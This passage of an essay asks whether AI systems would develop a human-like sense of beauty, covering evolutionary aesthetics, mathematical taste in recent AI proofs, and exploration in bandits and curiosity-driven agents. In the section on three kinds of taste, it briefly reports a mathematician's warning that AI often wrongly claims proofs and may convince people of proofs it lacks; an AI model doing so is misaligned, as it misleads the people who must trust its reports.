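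The networks in these studies could not choose to look longer at a scene and had nothing to give up for it. A better test of the by-product theory would use an agent that could see and act but had never learned from human ratings, captions or rewards for pleasing people. To support the theory, the agent would have to give up something it was trained to get, such as points or energy, to look longer at scenes people find beautiful, even when the scenes were no use to it.

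## Evolutionary explanations of the human sense of beauty

The vision networks described above could tell beautiful pictures from ugly ones, but nothing in them made them like the beautiful ones. Evolution made people like beauty, though biologists disagree about how. The disagreement matters for AI because some explanations could apply to almost any mind, while others depend on having had parents, mates and a childhood.

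### Taste or a certificate of health

Charles Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that female animals choose mates partly by a "taste for the beautiful", and that these choices, over generations, produced ornaments like the peacock's train. He thought an ornament could become attractive without being useful. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to disagree and treated bright colours as reliable signs of vigour. Davis and Arnocky (2022) argue in *Darwin Versus Wallace* that evolutionary psychologists have mostly sided with Wallace.

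A female who mates with a healthy male may get a better protector or pass on healthier genes, so selection should favour females who are attracted to signs of health. The biologist Amotz Zahavi added that the most trustworthy signs are those that burden the male, because a sickly male could not bear them.

The evidence that beauty evolved as a signal of a mate's quality is mixed. Some researchers found that peacocks with more eyespots on their trains mated more often, but others found that the number of eyespots varies too little among feral peacocks to explain which ones mate. The train also does not seem to slow the birds down, which does not fit well with Zahavi's idea that it is a handicap. In people, several studies found that women with attractive faces reported fewer past illnesses. The review *What Does Women's Facial Attractiveness Signal?* cites other studies, many much larger,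 that did not find this.

If Wallace was right, minds that choose partners tend to become attracted to signs of a good partner. An AI that could choose which other AIs to work with would also have a use for such signs, but it would learn nothing from symmetrical features or a clear complexion and might instead look for a record of kept promises or code that others can inspect.

### How a taste can run away

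The geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out how a preference for an ornament could spread even if the ornament had nothing to do with health. Suppose half the cocks in a flock have long tails, and 20 of the 100 hens will mate only with a long-tailed cock. The other 80 don't care, so 40 mate with each kind. Long-tailed cocks then get 60 matings and short-tailed cocks get 40.

The chicks of the 20 choosy hens can inherit a taste for long tails from their mother and a long tail from their father. A third of the chicks with long-tailed fathers have a choosy mother, while none of the chicks with short-tailed fathers do, so the genes for the taste and the genes for the tail now tend to occur together. When the long-tailed sons grow up and win extra mates, they spread the taste along with the tail, although only their daughters will express it. With more choosy hens, long tails bring a bigger advantage,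 and the taste and the tails increase together until long tails get so many cocks killed that the losses cancel out the extra matings.

Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick later put this process into equations. In their models, the outcome depends on the strength of the genetic link between taste and ornament relative to the ornament's genetic variation. If the link is relatively weak, the population settles into a balance, but if it is relatively strong, a chance event can set off a runaway.

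The ornithologist Richard Prum thinks biologists should assume this process by default and turn to explanations based on health or usefulness only when the evidence requires it. *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (Prum, 2013) describes the resulting standards of beauty as arbitrary and different between populations. Critics reply that the process is not a neutral default because it has specific requirements. For example, the preference has to be heritable, and its genes have to be linked to those for the ornament.

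Researchers have looked for that link with mixed results. *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences* reports that in one species of fruit fly, the genes that made males attractive also made females choosy. In a related species, the links were consistently positive but too weak to rule out chance. Davis and Arnocky cite a meta-analysis that found little sign of the link across many studies, though most such studies were too small to detect it reliably. They also cite another meta-analysis, which found that Fisher's process probably matters more in mate choice than good genes do.

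Runaway selection is the evolutionary account least favourable to convergence, because it can produce an intense love of something but chance largely determines what is loved. AIs that do not reproduce sexually could not go through Fisher's version, but Prum thinks culture can produce a similar feedback without genes. For example, Mozart's music changed what audiences could imagine music to be, which changed what other composers wrote. A population of AIs that made things for one another and kept making whatever proved popular might develop a taste this way that people would have no particular reason to share.

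Prum explains the beauty of flowers by the same kind of feedback, between petals and pollinators, which conflicts with Deutsch's view that beauty has an objective standard. Wind-pollinated trees such as oaks and elms have flowers that few people notice.

### Ears that were ready for the song

Runaway selection needs an initial preference, which may come from the senses. The best-known case is the túngara frog of Central America, which the biologist Michael Ryan has studied. The male makes a whining call and can add one or more short "chucks" to the end. Females choose a call with a chuck over one without about 84% of the time.

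In 1990 Ryan and his colleagues reported that one part of the female túngara frog's inner ear is most sensitive to pitches slightly lower than the average chuck, a note males add to their mating call. The deeper chucks of large males therefore stimulate it more. A related species whose males never chuck had the same tuning. Ryan concluded that this tuning, a sensory bias, was older than the chuck, and that males had evolved a sound to suit it. In an interview, *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990* (Sridhar 2017), Ryan recalled that some colleagues had thought the idea hostile to the study of adaptation. He replied that the brain has many jobs besides choosing mates, and that these affect what an animal finds attractive. He and a colleague later counted a couple of hundred studies supporting the idea.

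Túngara frogs have become a less convincing example of sensory bias. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, added a chuck to the calls of three related species that do not make one. Females chose the altered call in 11 of 20 trials in one species, 5 of 19 in another and 6 of 19 in the third, so none preferred it. An earlier experiment had found a preference in one of these species, but it used three chucks, which nearly doubled the energy of the call, and frogs generally prefer more energetic calls. Ron concluded that the chuck and the preference for it had evolved together, as they would under Fisher's process or if chucks were a sign of quality. He accepted that sensory bias has support in other animals, including some fish, birds and arthropods.

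Experiments with artificial networks come closest to testing a mind without the frog's evolutionary history. *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs* (1998) used simulated evolution to produce simple networks that could recognise the frog's call, without selecting them for any other preference. The networks still predicted very accurately how strongly real females would respond to many unfamiliar calls. This suggests that some preferences are by-products of the ability to recognise one's own species.

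In a later experiment, Phelps and Ryan gave networks different evolutionary histories before selecting them to recognise the same call (*History influences signal recognition*, 2000). All the networks became equally good at recognising it, but they responded differently to new sounds. The closer a network's history was to the one biologists had reconstructed for the frog, the better the network predicted the frog's responses. An AI could therefore perceive the human world as well as people do and still differ from them in which new things attract it.

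### People as judges of animal calls

If sensory bias shapes taste, animals with related senses should agree to some extent about what sounds good. *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* (James, Woolley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an online game. The game used 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species of birds, mammals, frogs and insects. Earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals preferred. The 4,196 human players listened to pairs of sounds and chose the one they liked more in each.

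People agreed with the animals 54.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That result was on the borderline of statistical significance. Agreement rose to 56.4% for pairs where the animals' preference was at least 2 to 1, and to 59.5% where it was at least 3 to 1. People also answered about a twentieth of a second faster when they chose the sound the animals preferred.

These percentages look tiny, but people were not very consistent. When players heard the same pair twice, they made the same choice only 63% of the time, so even someone who knew their tastes perfectly could predict at most about three-quarters of their answers. The overlap is still small, but it is a larger share of what could be predicted than the raw figures suggest.

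People and animals agreed about some kinds of sound more than others. Both liked added trills, clicks and chucks. Like frogs, people preferred deeper calls, and like crickets, they preferred the older chirp to a purr that some males have recently evolved. But zebra finches prefer the songs of males that learned from an adult, while people preferred the songs of males that grew up without a tutor. A finch may be listening for how well the singer learned its species' songs, which doesn't matter to a person.

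James and colleagues found no single acoustic feature that predicted the choices of both people and animals across all the pairs. The animals tended to prefer brighter and shorter sounds, while people tended to prefer lower ones. Harmony does not seem to be a shared standard either. In *Harmonic calls and indifferent females*, Akre, Bernal and colleagues (2014) found that túngara frogs do not prefer the combinations of notes that people hear as consonant.

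In the University of Texas at Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?*, Ryan explains the overlap between human and animal preferences by saying that "a neuron is a neuron, whichever animal you find it in". This explanation is reasonable, but it limits what the result can show about AI. The animals in the study all have nerve cells and listen for mates, whereas a "neuron" in an artificial network is a small calculation. Since creatures with this much biology in common agree only loosely, a machine that shared none of it might agree with people no more often than chance, unless it learned their preferences from them.

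### Good places to live

Gordon Orians and Judith Heerwagen proposed that people find a landscape beautiful when it resembles a place where their ancestors could have lived well, with water, food, shelter and a clear view of approaching danger. The theory fits the finding that people agree about landscapes more than about art. But people may agree because landscapes are easier to process, so the agreement does not show that the theory is right.

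*Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) treats habitat as one of many separate sources of beauty. Tooby and Cosmides think something looks beautiful if it has features that made it worth prolonged attention in the ancestral environment, even when nobody needed anything from it. They cite Mark Twain, who complained that the Mississippi lost its beauty for him once he learned to read it as a river pilot.

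By the same reasoning, a machine would favour very different places. A data centre does well where electricity is cheap and cooling water is plentiful, and a household robot does well near a charging point. Designers could give either machine a liking for such places, but it would not be a liking for lakes and meadows. Twain's remark also suggests that a mind that looks at everything with a purpose might miss the kind of beauty Tooby and Cosmides describe.

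### Stories as practice

Tooby and Cosmides used to teach that art was a by-product, but they changed their minds partly because of fiction. Accurate information helps an animal survive, so we would expect people to prefer it, yet most would rather read a novel than a textbook. People still care about truth elsewhere, and wouldn't read the Wall Street Journal if they knew its numbers were false. Tooby and Cosmides think that something in the mind turns off the usual dislike of falsehood for fiction, and that such a selective effect is unlikely to be an accident.

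They argue that people use a mental ability at some times and train it at others. Babies babble before they talk, and children chase each other before they need to escape from anything. Evolution made this practice enjoyable so that the young would do it when they were safe, fed and had nothing more urgent to do. Stories give people practice with situations that are rare or dangerous in real life. People also keep the facts of a story separate from their beliefs about the world. Someone who watches *King Lear* can learn that showy declarations are poor evidence of love without taking the play's events as fact.

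One evolutionary explanation of natural beauty is that some sights and sounds help the brain calibrate the senses. Stars, fire, running water and the sound of wind are much the same in every generation, so the brain can have built-in expectations about them and adjust the senses when what it perceives doesn't match. On this view, the calm pleasure of watching a fire is what that adjustment feels like.

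Tooby and Cosmides admit that many modern entertainments may train nothing, because people still respond to cues that marked useful practice long ago. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, since any art form that trains nothing can be explained as a response to outdated cues. It would help to know whether reading more novels makes people better judges of character, after allowing for the possibility that good judges of character read more novels.

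AI systems also need practice, and many get it in simulated worlds. But their developers choose and run the exercises, so the systems do not have to want to do them. Engineers can likewise adjust a camera using a printed chart that gives the camera no feeling of peace. Children also have to practise because they cannot inherit their parents' skills, whereas developers can copy a trained AI along with its skills. The practice explanation applies better to an AI that directs its own education over a long period. Such an AI might come to enjoy its exercises if its designers gave it a drive to practise, though the exercises would train abilities that people may not have.

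### Cheesecake and song

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the view that Tooby and Cosmides gave up. The National Humanities Center's *The Adaptive Function of Literature and the Other Arts* (2009) describes how he compares the arts to cheesecake, pornography and drugs. Cheesecake appeals to our evolved tastes for fat and sugar more strongly than any natural food does. Pinker thinks that music similarly exploits abilities and pleasures that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech. He accepts that stories may give people useful plans for problems they could face.

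If Pinker is right, nothing about intelligence or social life requires a mind to love music. That love depends on having the pleasures that music exploits, which an AI would lack unless its makers built them in or it picked them up from people. An AI with other drives might love something that exploits those drives in the same way. For Schmidhuber's curious agent, that would be a device that repeatedly encrypts zeros and then reveals the key.

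Many researchers reject this account because music exists in every known culture and seems to have social uses. The review *Early social communication through music* calls group bonding one of the most widely accepted explanations. People who sing and dance together feel closer, and a close group cooperates better. Supporters of a rival theory, credible signalling, object that if bonding was useful, people could have evolved to bond without spending hours singing. They suggest that a well-rehearsed performance, which a weak alliance could not fake at short notice, shows outsiders that the group has spent a long time together and would probably fight together.

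They explain lullabies in a similar way. A parent who sings to a baby is plainly paying attention to it, and the baby benefits from knowing this. Singing to babies is slower and steadier than speech and holds their attention well, but these features fit the bonding theory equally well, since a baby also needs a bond with its parent.

The theories differ over whether music creates a bond or advertises one that already exists. If it creates bonds, singing should work even when no outsiders are present, whereas people advertising a bond should sing more when there are others to impress. Few studies can distinguish between the two explanations. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* tested the signalling theory among hunter-gatherers in the Republic of Congo, but followed the singing of only five women. Some researchers combine the theories, suggesting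 for example that singing began with infant care and later helped larger groups to bond.

Another proposal is that music helps people remember. Rhythm and rhyme limit which word can come next, so a singer who forgets a line has clues to it. This explains why people without writing might put genealogies and routes into songs, but not why tunes without words are appealing. It also doesn't explain why a melody would have to be beautiful to be memorable, since advertising jingles can be memorable without being beautiful.

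AIs would not need music for most of these purposes. A machine that can store a text exactly does not need a tune to remember it, and one that has no infancy does not need lullabies. AIs would still sometimes have to prove that they were allies, but a musical performance would be a roundabout way to do it if others could inspect their goals. An AI that wanted people's trust would have more reason to learn to sing, but it could do so without valuing music for its own sake.

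## Whether discovery in mathematics and science needs a sense of beauty

Many mathematicians believe that beauty guides discovery, and that any intelligent mind needs this guidance. If they are right, an AI would need something like a sense of beauty to become a great mathematician, even if it had little use for beautiful music or landscapes.

Henri Poincaré gave the classic account of beauty's role in mathematical discovery in *Science and Method* (1908). He thought that a mathematician's unconscious mind tries out many combinations of ideas, and that the few that reach awareness are those that please the mathematician's sense of elegance. He believed these were also the most useful, because a pleasing arrangement lets the mind take in the whole and glimpse a general law. But he warned that when such an inspiration turns out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true.

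G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that beauty is the first test of mathematics and that ugly mathematics does not last. One of his examples was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. No finite list can contain every prime, because multiplying the primes on it together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. That number must therefore have a prime factor missing from the list. Hardy admired such proofs for being unexpected, economical and, in hindsight, inevitable. But he was mostly asking which mathematics deserves to last, not whether a sense of beauty helps people discover it.

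The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1963 that it was more important for equations to be beautiful than to fit experiment. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, who set aside his first equation for the electron because it disagreed with measurements. The equation failed only because it left out the electron's spin, and Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted it. Dirac's own equation of 1928 led him to predict the positron, a particle that Carl Anderson found in 1932.

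### How a feeling could shorten a search

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 10 plausible moves at each step. That makes 10^20 possible routes, far too many to check. A mathematician whose sense of what looks right rules out eight of the ten moves at each step has about a million (2^20) routes left.

Symmetry, economy and surprise might be signs of a promising idea. If a problem is symmetrical, one argument can cover many cases. Short arguments have fewer places to go wrong. A surprising link between two subjects lets people use the tools of one on the other. Mathematicians who spend years seeing which ideas work could learn to sense these advantages without being able to explain them.

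But the sense of beauty has to be very reliable. If it rules out the right move one time in 20, the chance that the right route survives a 20-step search is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Searching again with the same sense of beauty won't help if it rules out the same move again.

A numerical score could narrow the search for a proof or theory as much as a feeling of beauty could. Chess programs, for example, discard weak moves by estimating how good each resulting position is, and few people think the programs enjoy the moves they keep.

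### Euler's identity and Ramanujan's series

Mathematicians do seem to find beauty in mathematics. Zeki, Romaya and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates*, asked 15 mathematicians to rate 60 formulas from ugly to beautiful, then scanned their brains about two weeks later while they rated the formulas again. The more beautiful a mathematician found a formula, the more activity there was in a region at the front of the brain that also responds to beautiful pictures and music. The formula rated most beautiful was Euler's identity, 1 + *e*^(*iπ*) = 0, which links five of the most important numbers in mathematics.

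Understanding a formula only partly explained how beautiful people found it. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and of the 333 formulas people understood best, they rated 128 as neutral or ugly. The brain response to beauty remained after Zeki and colleagues controlled for understanding.

The psychologist Samuel Johnson and the mathematician Stefan Steinerberger found in 2019 that even people without advanced training agree to some extent about mathematical beauty. They asked volunteers how similar four simple mathematical arguments were in their beauty to four landscape paintings, and their answers matched one another's more often than chance would predict. The result was similar with piano music. *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, a later paper from Zeki's group, says that only people versed in mathematics can experience the beauty of its formulas. The two findings are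 compatible, since Johnson and Steinerberger used arguments that a beginner can follow.

Neither experiment tested whether the feeling helps anyone make discoveries, and the ratings give some reason to doubt that it does. The formula that Zeki's mathematicians found ugliest was Srinivasa Ramanujan's infinite series for 1/*π*, which Bill Gosper used in 1985 to calculate more than 17 million digits of *π*. They also gave a low rating to Riemann's functional equation, one of the main tools for studying prime numbers.

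### When taste lags behind

The philosopher James McAllister argues in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996) that scientists come to find a feature beautiful because theories that had it were successful. Astronomers had long relied on circles, for example, and Johannes Kepler's ellipses offended their taste even though they fitted the planets' movements much better. On this account, taste reflects past success, so it is a good guide until a field needs an idea unlike the ones that worked before.

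In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that physicists spent decades on theories such as supersymmetry partly because they found them beautiful. Supersymmetry pairs every known kind of particle with a heavier partner, but experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have not found these partners. Taste also misled Paul Dirac, who never accepted the standard theory of how light and electrons interact because he found its way of removing infinities ugly. The theory's predictions are among the most accurate in science.

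Poor taste does less harm in mathematics than in physics, because someone can usually check a proof within months, while physicists may wait decades for an experiment. If a mind can check ideas easily enough, it can still make discoveries with worse taste. This is one reason AI mathematics is a good test of Poincaré's claim.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He found a grid that gave slightly more than *n* pairs and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture with arrangements that have at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs for a fixed *δ* above zero. OpenAI had tried the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not built it to search through proof strategies.

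Nine mathematicians gave their reactions in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), and several found the result beautiful. Arul Shankar called the proof "a clean execution of a very beautiful idea", Noga Alon called its use of number theory elegant, and Melanie Matchett Wood also used the word "beautiful".

Their accounts of the search sound much less like Poincaré's. Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The model quickly tried a great many ideas, mostly attempts to refute the conjecture that nearly everyone believed. When it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof. Shankar credits some mixture of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions.

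In this case, the experts' sense of what was promising had misled them. Erdős's grid uses one simple number system, and the natural next step is to try a richer one. Will Sawin showed that any single system gives the same result as Erdős's, so there seemed to be no reason to go on. The model instead used an endless sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had considered something similar but found it "very scary", because it takes a lot of time and often fails. Thomas Bloom credits AI's successes to superhuman patience as well as wide knowledge.

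Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how much guidance a proof needs by the shortest series of yes-or-no hints that would let an expert finish it. Someone without the hints could try every combination, and *k* hints have 2^*k* combinations. A machine that can try 1,000 times as many ideas as a person can therefore do without about ten hints. A proof that needed 40 would take about a trillion attempts, so the machine would still need a good sense of which ideas to try. Gowers thinks this proof needed few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem would have needed many more. But he saw no obvious sign in the model's chain of thought that it searched less efficiently than people do.

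The model did not find the simplest proof. It balanced many prime numbers against one another, while the mathematicians used only one. People's first proofs are often clumsy too. However, the beauty Shankar admired was in the idea, and nothing suggests that the model looked for a more beautiful way to carry it out.

### An idea that smelled too easy

The second case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function called zeta lie on one line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. By 2020 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them are on the line. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%, after an employee asked it to attempt the whole hypothesis.

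Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. It then coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of itself that worked on separate tasks. Two developed the key ideas, and 30 tried to develop new ideas but failed.

Anthropic's transcript *How the one-half result was found* (2026) includes Claude's reasons for choosing what to try. Claude listed seven directions and launched four. It described one as "Low probability, enormous payoff, finite computation", which is close to calculating the value of information. It called part of another construction "cute", but said it "smells slightly too easy" and sent it to be checked. Poincaré's mathematician would have taken neatness as encouragement, but Claude also treated it as a reason for suspicion.

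Claude had judged the successful approach promising, but it worked for a reason Claude had not expected. A subagent was supposed to limit the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative directions of a mathematical form. It found that this count was always zero and therefore useless. It then counted the positive directions and used that count to show that at least half the zeros are on the line.

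Poincaré thought mathematicians rely on a sense of beauty to select ideas. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), testing did much of that selection. Each subagent had to try its method on functions that resemble zeta but violate the Riemann hypothesis. A method that would also prove the hypothesis for those functions had to be wrong. Most ideas failed quickly. One subagent assigned only to check technical details also found a simpler version of the argument, which the paper adopted. That could reflect a preference for elegance, but a simpler argument is also easier to check.

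### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it the next day. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof does not explain why the hypothesis is true.

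In a note that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes supplying much of the guidance himself. He decided which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. Claude then left him "in awe". The argument needed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" His reaction is very close to what Hardy meant by a step that is both unexpected and inevitable.

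Alpöge also says that the proof brings together all the beauty of number theory, and he expects others to simplify it massively. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already cut it to some 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Erdős liked to imagine a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. If that book has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it is certainly not 17 million lines long, and Claude and Alpöge established that the hypothesis is true without finding it.

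AI proofs can be short. Physics World describes how a language model solved, in under a page, an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's probabilistic approach, but the model took a different one. The article praises the result by referring to Erdős's book, his imagined collection of the most elegant proofs.

### Three kinds of taste

A mathematician's sense of beauty may help them estimate which lines of attack will succeed, make them prefer an elegant result to a clumsy one, and make them want elegant mathematics to exist. A machine could have one of these traits without the others, and only the first is needed to shorten a search.

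There is fairly good evidence that AI has learned to estimate which ideas will be fruitful. The √*X* suggestion and the speed with which OpenAI's model recognised the key idea are both hard to explain as luck. This ability presumably came from reading mathematics and from training that rewarded correct answers. But these cases are all successes, and Wood warns that people do not see the many times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. She adds that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Even in the work on zeta's zeros, most of Claude's ideas failed, so its estimates were useful largely because it could test many ideas and discard the bad ones.

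People also chose the problems in these cases. Daniel Litt points out that mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions, while the best independent AI results have come from working through lists that people wrote. Hardy's kind of beauty may matter more for deciding which questions are worth asking, and these cases provide little evidence about that. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at choosing questions too.

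There is little evidence that the models prefer elegant results. They can identify what mathematicians call elegant, and Claude uses words like "cute" and "clean" as mathematicians do, but it could have learned this from their writing. A better test would be to offer a model an elegant proof and a clumsy one, both correct and earning the same reward, and see whether it spends any of its own computing budget to get the elegant one.

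Nothing in these cases suggests that a model wants elegant mathematics to exist. If Lean accepted a long proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a model that did might keep looking for a shorter one, even if nobody had asked for it or would ever read it. Many mathematicians already look for shorter proofs of theorems they know to be true.

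## Whether effective exploration needs a love of novelty

The models that worked on the unit distance conjecture and the zeros of zeta tried many ideas that failed. Every learner has to decide how much effort to spend on options that may be worse than the best one it knows. For a simple version of this problem, mathematicians know how much exploring is enough, and the best strategies work without any liking for new things.

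### Two levers

An agent can pull either of two levers, and each pull gives it one point or nothing. One lever gives a point 50% of the time and the other 60%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it commits to one lever after a few pulls, bad luck may leave it with the worse one for good. If it keeps dividing its pulls equally, half of them will go to the worse lever.

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how much exploring is unavoidable. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives their result as a number of pulls. Over a long run of *T* pulls, a strategy that does well whatever the levers pay has to pull the worse one at least about ln *T* / *D* times. Here ln is the natural logarithm and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the levers' payoffs, the same measure that Brielmann and Dayan use in their model of beauty. For these levers:

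*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the agent has to pull the worse lever roughly 680 times in a million pulls. For a billion pulls the logarithm is about 20.7, and the required pulls of the worse lever rise only to about 1,000. The best strategies come close to these minimums.

The number grows so slowly because the chance of being misled by bad luck falls exponentially with the number of pulls. After *n* pulls, a lever that pays 60% of the time has roughly an e^(−0.0204*n*) chance of having paid no more than 50% of the time. An agent with a million pulls ahead could lose a great deal by giving up on the better lever, so it needs to reduce that chance to about one in a million, which takes about 680 pulls. With a thousand times as many pulls ahead, it needs only about 340 more.

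*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a family of strategies based on "optimism in face of uncertainty". The agent scores each lever by its average payoff so far plus a margin for uncertainty, then pulls the lever with the higher score. One version of the margin is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of pulls so far and *n* is the number of pulls of that lever. Suppose the agent has pulled the first lever 900 times, averaging 0.6, and the second 100 times, averaging 0.5. The scores are 0.72 and 0.87, so it pulls the second lever. Once it has pulled the second lever 300 times in total, still averaging 0.5, the scores are 0.73 and 0.72, and it returns to the first.

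The margin is there only because the neglected lever might pay more, though someone watching might think the agent was curious about it. An agent that enjoyed unfamiliar levers for their own sake would pull them too often and earn less. Yudkowsky's cheesecake eater follows the same reasoning on a larger scale when it experiments for a brief period.

### When the levers change

The calculation assumes that each lever's payout rate never changes. By the billionth pull, an agent exploring at the minimum rate tries the worse lever only about once in 20 million pulls. If that lever started paying 90% of the time, the agent could lose 0.3 points a pull for 20 million pulls, or 6 million points, before it tried the lever again.

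An agent has to explore much more in a changing world. *On Limited-Memory Subsampling Strategies for Bandits* (2021) gives the minimum loss when payoffs change abruptly, which in the worst case grows with the square root of the product of the number of pulls and the number of changes. If a change comes every thousand pulls, a run 100 times as long has 100 times as many changes, so the loss is also 100 times as large. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) reaches a similar result for payoffs that keep changing at random, since whatever the agent learns goes out of date. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) applies the term to any setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

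This supports the critics who said that an AI with inventive rivals could never settle on one recipe, although much of this exploration is rechecking old options. How often the agent explores depends on how fast the world changes, and if the world stopped changing, the agent would gradually stop exploring.

### Rewarding surprise

The lever problem is easy partly because the agent has a list of everything it can do. In most real problems it has to find its options, and a payoff may come only after a long series of correct moves. A standard test is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player carries keys through a maze of dangerous rooms and scores very rarely. Reinforcement learning programs usually begin by acting more or less at random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a program acting at random picks up the first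 key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

Researchers deal with this by adding an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest kind is based on visit counts. If the bonus is 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a place, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Game screens rarely repeat exactly, so many programs instead reward the agent for prediction errors, as Schmidhuber's first curious machines did. As the agent's predictions improve, the bonus for familiar places shrinks and the agent goes elsewhere.

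The noisy TV problem also turned up in this game. Burda and colleagues had made the game repeat some of the agent's moves at random, so that the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen went back and forth between two rooms. At the doorway it could not predict whether its next step would take it through, so its errors never went away. It scored 400 points, while the same kind of program with no bonus scored 2,497.

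Burda and colleagues instead had the agent predict something that involves no chance. A second network, with random connections that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the agent earns a bonus for failing to predict them. A given screen always produces the same numbers, so errors come mostly from unfamiliarity. This agent scored 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, well above the average human score of 4,753. But the method made little difference in two other difficult games, and in a third, *Pitfall!*, the agent found no points.

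Burda and colleagues gave one agent the novelty bonus but no reward for points. In four of five runs with the best settings, it still reached 6,700 points at its peak, because it needed keys to get into new rooms. Novelty was this agent's goal and the keys were a means, whereas the usual argument about instrumental value treats novelty as the means. After an agent that received both rewards had collected all the points it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

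The novelty bonus also did little to encourage planning ahead. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. The agent rarely saved them because the bonus for doing so was too small. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that adding older bonuses to a stronger learning program produced higher scores than their inventors had reported, so some of the differences between published methods came from the learning programs rather than the bonuses.

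*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes reliable exploration in noisy environments as an open problem. Its method returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, which Burda and colleagues had considered to require too much computation at large scale.

### Language models told to look around

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, which can make them worse at exploring because they act on what they expect to find. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed several models in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They gave the models no task except to gather as much useful information as possible in up to 100 steps, then measured what share of the important places, objects and facts each model found. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Qwen3-4B,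 a small open model, found 28.5%. The small models often repeated themselves or stopped early.

Ye and colleagues then had Qwen3-4B attempt tasks with notes from each model's exploration. Claude's notes raised Qwen's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, but notes from Qwen's own exploration lowered it by 2.2, so Qwen did worse with notes from poor exploration than with no exploration at all.

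Training Qwen3-4B only to complete tasks reduced the share of things it found when exploring from 28.5% to 18.8%. Ye and colleagues also trained the model with one exploration session for every five attempts at a task, rewarding it for the share of things it found. This model succeeded at tasks 77.2% of the time, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. When it could explore before a task, it succeeded 79.5% of the time. In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks repeated actions 63.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for agents also trained to explore.

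Exploration was useful here, but ordinary training did not produce it in the small models. However, the reward was for finding things on a list that researchers had written, and nobody could write such a list for an unexplored field. Claude's high score shows that it can explore well when asked, but not that it would choose to explore if nobody asked.

### Minds that can be copied

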